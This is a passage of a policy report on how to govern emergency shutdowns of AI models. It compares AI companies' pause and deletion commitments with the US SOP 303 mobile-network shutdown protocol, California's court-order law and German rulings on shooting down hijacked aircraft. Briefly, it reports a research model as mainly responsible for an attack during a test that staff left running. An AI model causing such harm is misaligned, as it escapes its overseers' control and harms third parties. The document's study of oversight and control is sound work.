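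The pause was probably a fresh decision rather than an application of the published trigger. Business Standard attributes it to the Hugging Face attack, in which Astra played no part, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. The threshold itself led to stronger safeguards and a plan to start with a limited group of users. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework while applying it. In November the company said it had also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So companies do stop or delay models to their own disadvantage, though not always under a rule published beforehand.

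### What stays inside the companies

Outsiders can read the thresholds but not all the criteria for deciding whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mentions a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. That is reasonable, since an attacker could learn from the list what to ask for.

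Anthropic's Risk Reports also come in three versions: a redacted one for the public, one with fewer redactions for most staff, and the full report for at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report. Anthropic narrowed access because some information was too sensitive to circulate in a growing company, but in the same update it committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version.

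Anthropic's published policy no longer commits it to preparing for an emergency. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to write internal procedures for pausing training, for security incidents involving model weights, and for severe jailbreaks, including when to restrict access to a model. It also promised to run exercises. The governance commitments in version 3.4 mention neither the procedures nor the exercises. Anthropic may well still do both, and it took two models offline within hours in June.

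This part of the doctrine can matter more than the thresholds. OpenAI's on-call staff could not have used a threshold for releasing a model to decide whether to end the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Version 2.2, then in force, summarised the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The detailed clauses set out what would happen if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had ready:

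1. Anthropic could use temporary measures, as long as they gave the same level of assurance.
2. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from users and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was protecting the weights from theft, it would delete them.
3. If a model in training turned out to be at least as capable as the one that needed better security, "we will pause training" until that security was ready.

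Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix retains a promise to delay, but only for models that cross the automated-research threshold and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

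Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic would also have to judge its rivals' models and safeguards, often from incomplete information, according to the appendix.

Version 2.2 required at least enough security to prevent a state from stealing a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Version 3.0 has nearly the same threshold but moves that level of security to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on how to achieve it.

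Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite drew on more than two years' experience with the policy. Its main reason was a collective-action problem: if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic had also come to think that listing the controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

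Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might. Anthropic had indeed warned, in a footnote to version 2.2, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy.

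But the footnote doesn't fully excuse the change. Its exception applied only after a certain event, and Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company could have kept the promise and waited to see whether it needed the exception.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. In a second post, he concludes that the new policy depends on trust because Anthropic can alter it at any time. He reads it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

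Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, since one company's pause adds little safety if several others have similar models. But the same competition made the promise likely to fail from the start, and Anthropic could have foreseen that in 2023. People who took the promise at face value have a fair complaint.

### Can a company bind itself?

The episode supports the claim that a rule does not bind people who can rewrite it, at least in the case of Anthropic's board. The promise to pause would have mattered most when pausing meant falling behind, and the board removed it because it expected to face that situation.

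The claim is less convincing about everyone below the board. A product manager at Anthropic could not ignore the policy. To change it, the company had to make a formal proposal, get the board's approval, publish the new version and then face the criticism. According to Anthropic's public log of the policy, the company admitted in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. That disclosure suggests that the people responsible took the rule seriously. In the same update, however, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Mowshowitz counts the stronger safeguards that Anthropic built under the old policy among its successes.

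Anthropic can also change when a commitment applies without changing the commitment itself. Its remaining duty to delay depends on the automated-research threshold, which the company redefined in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic's reason is that progress may well then continue at the same rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this change and a revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

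These changes may be honest corrections to a definition that the company says has been difficult to get right. Outsiders can read the reasons for a change but can't easily tell whether it corrects the definition or just suits the company, because Anthropic decides both what the threshold is and whether its models have crossed it. Legislatures can rewrite their rules too, but unlike Anthropic, they don't lose revenue when a model is stopped.

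### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company, because it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". When it retires a model, it interviews the model and keeps a report.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through its full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that retiring models has drawbacks for users who value them, limits research, and may pose risks to AI safety and to the models' welfare.

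Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every released model conflicted with its Responsible Scaling Policy for at least seven weeks. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which applied until 24 February, Anthropic would delete weights it could not secure. Anthropic thought deletion very unlikely, but an engineer dealing with a serious break-in would have had contradictory instructions. The current policy resolves the conflict by having no deletion clause, but the risk behind the old clause remains because stored weights can be stolen.

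Anthropic could abandon its promise to preserve model weights, as it abandoned its promise to pause, and outsiders cannot easily check that it still has every set of weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a legal duty to preserve weights, but only after a federal order.

### Why companies might be the right authors

A developer usually knows what its model can do before anyone else knows the model exists. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was not on sale, so an official would have struggled to define in advance when to intervene against it. The developer also controls the system directly. OpenAI could pause its own training without a statute or a court order, and without first establishing which company's system was causing the problem.

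Company rules are also easier to revise than statutes. In 2024 Anthropic decided against having its board approve evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. A legislature would find it even harder to keep up with those changes. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. If a statute had used that threshold, officials would now be enforcing it even though the developer itself had trouble measuring it.

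These are good reasons to let companies design the tests and operate the switch, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. Expertise in measuring a model's hacking ability does not settle how much danger the public should bear, and the company also profits from releasing the model.

Anthropic more or less accepts this. In version 3.4 it writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. He still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. His proposal follows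 naturally from the February rewrite, because a company that thinks it cannot slow down alone has good reason to want a law that slows everyone.

### What outsiders can see and what they can change

State laws have so far mostly required companies to write and publish their own rules. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California can therefore hold a company to a published trigger, but only until the company changes it.

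Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary safety policies. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in other compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If a promise to stop a model appears only in a company's voluntary policy, California probably cannot enforce it as part of the compliance framework.

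New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The 72-hour deadline makes officials more likely to learn of an incident while they can still respond, but it doesn't let them change the conditions under which a company pauses or shuts down a model.

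Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits do not start until 2028. An auditor could reveal that a company had ignored its own trigger for pausing or shutting down a model, which published documents cannot show, but could not impose a stricter trigger.

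The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards specify when a company must stop a model, they could give outsiders some influence over that decision. A company could legally reject the standards, but after the June order against Anthropic it might feel pressure to accept them.

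Embedded evaluators have the most access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

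METR is well placed for this work because it introduced the idea on which Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its staff may be able to compare a company's published policy with how people inside apply it. Neither California nor New York requires anyone independent to make that comparison. METR's staff still cannot change the policy or give orders. If they saw on-call engineers leave a test like OpenAI's running, they could argue with the engineers and write about it later, but only the company could end the test.

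## The unpublished American protocol for shutting down mobile networks

Since 2006 the US government has had a protocol for cutting off mobile-phone service in an emergency, called Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). Most of it is unpublished, unlike the AI companies' safety policies, which are internal doctrine but public. SOP 303 is the closest precedent for shutting down an AI service under unpublished rules. In both cases, private companies run a service that millions of people depend on, and officials may want to switch it off for everyone to stop a few people.

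### From four New York tunnels to a federal protocol

After the July 2005 bombings of London's transport system, American authorities suspected that New York's tunnels might also be targets, so they cut mobile service in four of them without warning the phone companies or the public. The shutdown lasted almost two weeks, according to Fordham IPLJ's *The FOIA Fight for SOP 303* (2015). NSTAC's *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a review by the committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, describes disorder in government and industry when people most needed their phones.

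The committee asked for a simple process in which the government would "speak with one voice" and phone companies would receive only decisions that it had authenticated. The National Communications System, a federal body that no longer exists, approved SOP 303 on 9 March 2006. The public knows the procedure mainly from NSTAC's one-paragraph summary:

1. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's designee, or an official at the operations centre of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides to cut service. The area may be a single tunnel or bridge, or an entire metropolitan area.
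2. The National Coordinating Center (NCC), a unit of DHS, authenticates the request. It also asks the requester a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary.
3. The NCC notifies the phone companies in the area.
4. Once the NCC determines that the shutdown is no longer necessary, it starts a similar process to restore service.

This summary leaves it unclear who makes the final decision. The state adviser decides, but the NCC's questions would be pointless if it could not refuse a request after hearing bad answers. It is also unclear whether a phone company may refuse. *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Rogers, 2015), the appeal ruling on the protocol's secrecy, quotes DHS describing the process as "voluntary". Yet the first step in the released text of DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303* is headed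 "Order Received". The summary also gives no time limit for a shutdown.

### The lawsuit over the text

On 10 July 2012 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the protocol's full text, its list of questions, and any instructions for carrying out a shutdown. EPIC argued that nobody could have an informed debate about shutdown powers without knowing what the existing rule contained.

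DHS replied in August that it could not find any relevant records, although EPIC had asked for the document by name. According to the first ruling in the case, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (Boasberg, 2013), EPIC appealed within the department and then sued, and DHS eventually found one document, SOP 303 itself, which included the questions and the instructions. DHS released a sentence on the protocol's purpose, some headings and the title of an appendix. EPIC did not contest the removal of officials' names and telephone numbers, so the case concerned the other redactions.

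DHS made its security argument in a sworn declaration by James Holzer, who ran its freedom-of-information operations. Holzer said that someone who knew the verification methods could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown, or turn the network back on while a signal could still detonate a bomb. He also said that a bomber who learned when and how officials use the procedure could plan around it. In either case, the shutdown might fail and people near the bomb might die.

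To withhold SOP 303, DHS relied on two of the Act's exemptions for law-enforcement records. One covers techniques for "investigations or prosecutions". Judge Boasberg ruled in November 2013 that this exemption did not apply, because SOP 303 is meant to prevent explosions rather than investigate them. Late in the case, DHS's lawyers had added that stopping a bomb preserves evidence, but the judge called this argument "too little, too late".

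The other reason covers records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or safety of "any individual". Boasberg held that the government must identify the people at risk with some specificity. "Anyone near an unexploded bomb" could include anyone in the country, so he ordered disclosure. He said he was not judging whether publication was in the national interest, and suspended the order so the government could appeal, classify the document or ask Congress for a new exemption.

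The government appealed and won in February 2015. For the appeals court, Judge Rogers held that "any individual" has its ordinary meaning, and that nobody can know in advance who will be near a bomb. This is the better reading, because under Boasberg's the government could keep a document secret to protect a small group of officers but not to protect a crowd.

The ruling is less satisfying on how anyone would check the government's claims. EPIC had suggested that DHS classify the protocol if it was so dangerous. The court accepted that this was impractical, because DHS must share the text with state officials and phone companies. It relied on Holzer's declaration as evidence of the danger and remarked that at some point "the element of trust takes over". It also presumed that the NCC knows the importance of restoring service promptly. None of this tested whether the questions in SOP 303 were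 good ones, and the court left the balance between secrecy and public interest to Congress.

Rogers sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether DHS could safely release any parts of the document. On 11 January 2016, the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal. By that July the government had released some heavily redacted portions, according to EPIC's *Internet Kill Switch*, but four years after the request the public still could not read the conditions for a shutdown.

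### BART's three-hour shutdown

San Francisco's transit agency, the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), cut phone service in 2011 without using SOP 303. A BART police officer had shot and killed Charles Hill at a station on 3 July. Protesters blocked train doors there on 11 July, and one climbed onto a train. In an open letter to passengers, BART counted 96 disrupted trains, about two-thirds of those running in the rush hour. It mainly feared that stalled trains would cause platforms to fill until someone fell onto the electrified track.

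In August BART's police learned that activists were planning a second protest for the 11th and would coordinate by phone, texting each other the positions of officers. At 4 p.m. that day BART cut mobile service on underground platforms in part of its system, and it restored service at 7 p.m., an hour earlier than planned. Federal law prohibits jamming phone signals, but BART controlled some of the transmitters in its system and turned them off (Route Fifty, 2011). It told the phone companies shortly beforehand.

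People have often linked this shutdown to SOP 303. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* still describes BART as having "supposedly" used the protocol. Government lawyers Verrilli, Mizer and colleagues denied this in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed at the Supreme Court in November 2015, saying that BART had acted without coordinating with DHS. Early reports that DHS used SOP 303 after the Boston Marathon bombing were also false, according to Vice's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*. Such rumours spread easily when the public cannot see the rule or any record of its use.

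BART then posted a draft policy for public comment in October 2011. It took up suggestions from the American Civil Liberties Union and its own citizen review board, and published the revised text before the board considered it. The *Proposed Cell Service Interruption Policy* required strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity that threatened safety, property or train services. A shutdown also had to be essential, likely to work, and limited to the necessary places and times. The policy's examples included hostage situations and the use of phones to set off explosives.

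The draft left the decision to the general manager. Board members objected, and the version they adopted unanimously on 1 December required an operational procedure for making the decision. BART's *Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions* (2011) adds that BART must promptly report any shutdown to first responders and to the board. Publishing a draft clearly improved the rule, but the adopted version may not have ruled out a repeat of August. The final text, BART's *Cell Service Interruption Policy*, still lists "substantial disruption of public transit service", which the July protest had certainly caused, among the circumstances that can justify a shutdown.

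The policy was also still internal doctrine. State Senator Alex Padilla complained that it allowed shutdowns "with no court review", in the words of California Newswire. He pointed out that California had for decades required a court order to cut off traditional telephone lines.

### California's court order

Padilla's first bill passed both houses in 2012 with no votes against it, but Governor Jerry Brown vetoed it (California Legislature, *Complete Bill History* (2012)). A second bill, SB 380, passed the Assembly 77 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0 (LegiPlex (2013)). Brown signed it in September 2013, and it took effect the following January.

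Under the statute, which Public.Law reproduces, a state or local body that wanted to cut service for public safety or to prevent crime first needed an order from a judge. The judge had to find three things:

1. There was probable cause to believe that someone was using the service, or would use it, for an unlawful purpose.
2. Without immediate action, there would be serious, direct and immediate danger to public safety, health or welfare.
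3. The shutdown was narrowly tailored so that it did not unlawfully infringe free speech or other rights.

The order had to identify the customers, cell sector or area affected, and could last only as long as reasonably necessary. It also had to set out how officials would tell the phone company to restore service.

In an extreme emergency that involved immediate danger of death or great bodily injury, officials could shut down service without a court order if they had no time to get one and the shutdown met the same three conditions. They then had six hours to apply for an order. If the emergency made that impossible, they had up to 24 hours, but had to explain the delay under penalty of perjury and send the court a signed statement within the first six. They also had to announce the application on their website, unless the emergency justified not doing so.

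This exception mostly answers the worry that a court order takes too long. An official who believed that a bomber was about to dial a number could have cut service at once and seen a judge that evening. BART would have struggled to use the exception, because its police had the detailed plans on 10 August and its lawyers probably had time to find a judge before the next afternoon.

Under the law, if an order fell "within the federal Emergency Wireless Protocol", meaning SOP 303, officials had to serve it on the state's emergency agency instead of the phone company. Because SOP 303 was unpublished, a town's lawyer could not look up which orders fell within it. The California Law Revision Commission's *Government Interruption of Communication Service* (2015) recommended making the state and federal procedures fit together better. Its main criticism was that the law did not guarantee a chance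 for judicial review after a shutdown.

In 2017, California repealed the 2013 law and replaced it with a stronger one, the California Legislature's *Government interruption of communications* (2017). The new law keeps the court order requirement, the emergency exception and the deadlines. If officials cut off someone's service, that person can now ask a court to restore it. The old law would have expired in 2020, but the new one has no end date, and FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* (2026) lists it as current.

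The new law also replaces the reference to the federal protocol with a test that anyone can apply. If a shutdown would affect every customer in an area, officials must send the order to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which decides whether to ask the federal government to carry it out. The largest shutdowns may therefore still go through the unpublished federal protocol after a public procedure involving a judge.

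A wider gap is that the California law binds only state and local bodies. As worded, it would require the state's homeland security adviser to get a judge's order to request a shutdown in a San Francisco tunnel, but a DHS official could request the same shutdown without one.

### People who need to call for help

Cutting mobile service to stop a bomb also stops nearby people from calling an ambulance or reporting a suspicious bag. Engineers can restore the network in minutes, but that won't undo the harm to someone who had a heart attack and couldn't call for help. BART recognised in its final policy that any interruption "poses serious risks" to public safety.

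For the August 2011 shutdown, BART assigned more than 120 extra police and staff with radios to four stations and the trains between them. Passengers could use telephones on the platforms and intercoms in the carriages. BART received no reports of passenger emergencies during the shutdown, which is mildly reassuring, though people without a working phone are also less able to report one. SOP 303 allows shutdowns as large as a metropolitan area, and no agency could post staff with radios throughout an area that size.

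The 2017 law deals with this danger more directly than the 2013 one. Officials must state that they have considered the practical disadvantages, including any disruption of emergency calls, and the judge must find that people would still have "ample alternative means of communication". The AI Kill Switch Act has no equivalent. A similar finding for AI would require officials to check that a hospital had a working fallback before they cut off its model.

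### Which parts need to be secret

Much of what a shutdown rule contains has been public for years without evident harm. NSTAC revealed in 2007 who may request a shutdown under SOP 303 and which office checks the request. California has published its conditions and deadlines since 2013. When the government argued for secrecy before the Supreme Court, it cited no attack or forged request that these disclosures had made easier. This is limited evidence against keeping the whole rule secret, because shutdowns are rare and the government might not disclose a forged request.

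DHS has a strong case for withholding the verification methods and the direct telephone numbers, because an impostor could use them and the public does not need them to judge whether the rule is sensible. Whether to withhold the list of questions is harder to decide. Someone who had read it could rehearse convincing answers, but the questions are also the closest thing SOP 303 has to a trigger, and without them outsiders cannot tell how much danger justifies shutting down a city's mobile networks.

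DHS could publish the conditions in general terms, as California did, and keep the exact questions secret. A bomber might try to exploit published conditions, but DHS has already disclosed the most useful one by naming radio-activated bombs as the main reason for a shutdown. The same division would work for AI, because the definition of an emergency can be public even though a company needs a secret way to check that a shutdown order is genuine.

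The law would put little pressure on officials to divide an AI protocol in this way. CISA, which would write the technical rules under the AI Kill Switch Act, now also runs the NCC (CISA's *National Coordinating Center for Communications* describes the center's present work). If CISA wrote an internal protocol for AI shutdowns and could show that it served to prevent crime or maintain security, the 2015 ruling would probably let the agency withhold most of the protocol without classifying it.

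## The German law on shooting down hijacked aircraft

Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with its passengers on board. The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, had debated this power, and the conditions for using it were public, unlike those in SOP 303. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the power down in February 2006, before any minister had used it.

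### The trigger and the reasons for writing it down

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and a much smaller hijacking in Frankfurt prompted the Act, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. Two fighter jets took off and the police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He was allowed to make his call and then landed. The incident does little to support a power to shoot, because waiting turned out to be right.

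The Act set out an escalation:

1. The armed forces had to check the aircraft and try to warn and divert it.
2. If that failed, they could force it off course or make it land, threaten to use force, or fire warning shots.
3. If even that could not prevent a disaster, section 14(3) allowed them to attack the aircraft. It had to be the only way to avert an imminent danger, and the circumstances had to indicate that someone intended to use the aircraft against human lives.

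Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member standing in for the minister, could order the last step.

The Bundestag could have chosen not to legislate and left the decision to whoever held office that day. It later told the Federal Constitutional Court that it had to choose between doing nothing and writing a rule at the very edge of what law can regulate. Without a statute, a pilot who obeyed an order to shoot might face a homicide charge. Otto Schily, the interior minister, wanted "legal certainty and legal clarity, especially for the soldiers" (quoted in Federal Constitutional Court, 2012). The Bundestag also thought it almost inconceivable that anyone would ever use the power.

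The debate did not settle whether the air force could kill innocent passengers. The fuller text of the judgment summarises each side's submissions (Federal Constitutional Court, 2006). The Greens, who had voted for section 14(3), believed it did not allow the air force to kill such passengers. The government argued that the strict conditions ruled out shooting at a plane with innocent people on board, but also that such people were "part of the weapon". According to the political monthly Blätter, some members who had voted for the Act said they had not voted to kill passengers, while others said that was exactly what they had wanted. The court found no exception for passengers in the text of section 14(3), and most of the Bundestag's representatives at the hearing agreed.

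The government and the opposition also disagreed over whether an ordinary statute was enough. The opposition wanted to amend the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, but neither side had the votes for an amendment, so the government passed its version as ordinary legislation. President Horst Köhler raised constitutional concerns before signing it, according to *Abermals Nachhilfe aus Karlsruhe* by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union. His signature left the constitutional question to the court.

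### The judgment of February 2006

Six people who often travelled by air, among them the lawyer Burkhard Hirsch, brought the case. Complainants normally have to show that a law directly affects their own rights. The court accepted that flying often was enough, since it would be unreasonable to make them wait until the air force fired on their plane. Judges could therefore review an irreversible act before it happened. The six probably could not have challenged an unpublished instruction in the same way.

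The best-known part of the judgment concerns human dignity. Under the Basic Law the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane can neither escape nor influence what happens, and if the state shoots them down, it kills them as a means of saving others. The court concluded that no statute may authorise this, and rejected five arguments to the contrary:

- **Consent.** The court called the idea that passengers agree to this risk by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction".
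- **They will die anyway.** A person's life has the same protection however little of it remains.
- **They are part of the weapon.** This treats the victims as things, which is what the dignity guarantee forbids.
- **A duty to sacrifice oneself for the community.** The court left open whether such a duty exists, because the Act dealt with crimes and not with attempts to destroy the state.
- **The duty to protect people on the ground.** The state has this duty, but may fulfil it only by constitutional means.

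The second argument is the hardest to dismiss, because refusing to shoot may leave the passengers to die along with many people on the ground. The court accepted that consequence, and it also doubted that anyone could know in time that the passengers were doomed.

Pilots and cabin crews provided the evidence for that doubt. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit explained that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, that their pilots learn little even in ideal weather, and that a hijacker's aims remain a matter of speculation to the end. The cabin crews' union added that information passes from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation on board may change within seconds. The minister would therefore decide on suspicion. Vereinigung Cockpit concluded that an order based on established facts would probably come too late, so the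 scheme could work only if officials overreacted from the start.

The court separately faulted the use of the armed forces. Except for defence, the Basic Law lets them act inside Germany only where it expressly says so. They may help the states' police after a natural disaster or an especially grave accident. The court accepted that an imminent, deliberate crash could count as such an accident, but held that soldiers helping the police could not use military weapons such as a fighter jet's guns. It also objected that a minister would usually make the decision, although the Basic Law assigns it to the whole cabinet when the danger extends beyond one state.

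The court saw no dignity problem in shooting down an unmanned aircraft or one carrying only attackers. It reasoned that attackers can save themselves by turning away or landing, so they bear the risk of any remaining uncertainty about their intentions. The court nevertheless held all of section 14(3) void, because the federal parliament had no power to authorise the use of military weapons for this purpose.

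### Jung says he would give the order anyway

Less than three weeks later Franz Josef Jung, the defence minister, told a Berlin newspaper that he would order a shootdown if people's lives were in immediate danger. He relied on an "extra-legal emergency", the idea that extreme need can justify an official breaking the law. DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007) reports that in September 2007 he repeated to the magazine Focus that he would give the order "if there were no other way". He said that he wanted the constitution clarified but that the governing coalition could not agree on how.

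In the same interview, Jung also said that he and the air force's leaders had decided that only pilots willing to carry out such an order should fly, according to *Haltung der Bundesregierung zum Abschuss bedrohlicher Flugzeuge* (Ströbele, Wieland and colleagues, 2007), a parliamentary question from the Greens. An officer at an air-defence centre told another newspaper that, because of prior agreements, a refusal was "not imaginable".

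DW's *Fighting Terrorism* (2007) reported that Green leaders called for Jung's dismissal or a public reprimand, while his Christian Democratic colleagues tended to support him. In the Bundestag, Petra Pau (2007), of the Left party, accused the Christian Democrats of relying on "something like customary law" to use the army at home. Jung had at least been open about his intentions, but he had announced that he would order pilots to do something that, according to the court, no statute could permit. A pilot who obeyed would lack the legal protection Schily had wanted to provide.

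In January 2008 Germany's federal government denied that Jung or any other superior had asked pilots how they would behave (Bundesregierung 2008). It said that the minister "issues only lawful orders" and that the response to a hijacked plane could be decided only case by case. These answers avoid the main question of whether an order to shoot down a passenger plane would be lawful. Because the court had ruled on incidents short of war, the government would treat the response as national defence if terrorist aggression was serious enough to trigger the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Officials could then avoid the ruling by classifying a hijacking as aggression of that kind.

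The intention to shoot down hijacked aircraft clearly outlasted section 14(3), since Jung's condition, that there be no other way, closely resembles the one in that section. The fighters, the air-security centre and the statutory steps leading up to a shootdown also remained. The evidence for an unwritten arrangement with the pilots is weaker, because it consists of Jung's own remark and one unnamed officer's account, against an official denial. Jung could have selected willing pilots without formally questioning them, though it is hard to see how.

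The judgment still left a minister who gave the order and a pilot who carried it out at risk of prosecution, because the court did not decide how criminal law would treat them. A later minister was also free to disagree with Jung. But in 2005 the public could read the government's intentions in a statute, while after the judgment they could learn them only from interviews and evasive parliamentary answers.

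### The whole cabinet must decide

The court has two panels, called senates, and the second disagreed with parts of the 2006 judgment. In 2012 all the judges met to settle the differences and decided that the armed forces could use military weapons after all, but only as a last resort and only when a catastrophe was under way or about to happen.

The judges were stricter about who decides. When a danger extends beyond one state, the cabinet must decide as a body, even in an emergency. It cannot delegate the decision to one minister, parliament cannot reassign it by statute, and nobody can use unwritten emergency powers to avoid this requirement. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013) then declared void the provision that let the defence minister decide when the cabinet could not meet in time.

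This makes the power very hard to use against an airliner. The Bundestag itself had told the court that a commercial aircraft at cruising speed inevitably crosses several states. The cabinet would therefore have to decide before the air force could even fire a warning shot. The judges knew time would be short, but held that the Basic Law's drafters had chosen these words deliberately after a long and bitter debate.

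Justice Gaier agreed with the court about the cabinet but dissented on military weapons. The government had recently tried to amend the Basic Law to allow them but lacked a large enough majority. Gaier thought the court had now given the government what parliament had refused. His objection has some force, because this part of the public rule changed without a vote.

### Drones and the 2026 amendment

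The 2012 decision did not revive section 14(3), but it allowed parliament to authorise weapons against aircraft with nobody on board. Parliament did so in 2026, after a rise in reports of drones over power stations and other critical sites. The new section 15a lets the armed forces use weapons or other means, such as jammers, against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident.

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the bill for this change, also made the decision faster. For a danger within one state, the defence minister used to decide in consultation with the interior minister. Now the defence ministry decides and can delegate the decision to its own staff. The Basic Law allows this because it doesn't specify who decides in such cases. But the bill's explanatory notes also mention simultaneous drone attacks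 in many places, and if those places were in different states, the cabinet would still have to decide.

The published test for shooting is looser than the 2005 test. The notes say that the armed forces may shoot only if someone apparently means to use the drone against people or critical facilities and there is no other way to stop it. The section itself contains neither condition, though a court would probably require the second because of the 2012 decision. The old duty to check and warn the aircraft first does not apply. The bill has no expiry date and requires no evaluation.

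Parliament dealt with the bill quickly. The government sent it to the Bundestag on 12 December 2025, six experts gave evidence at a public hearing in January, and the Bundestag passed it on 26 February with support from the governing parties and the far-right AfD, as Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reported. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, let it through on 6 March, according to Stemmler's *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (2026).

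*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) records the objections. The Left argued that the section exceeded the Basic Law's limits on the army, and that shooting down a drone carrying chemical or radioactive material would not avert the danger. The Greens thought the section changed almost nothing and left federal and state authorities free to blame each other. In August, after an incident involving military explosives, von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues called for uniform national rules in *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* (2026).

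### What carries over to AI

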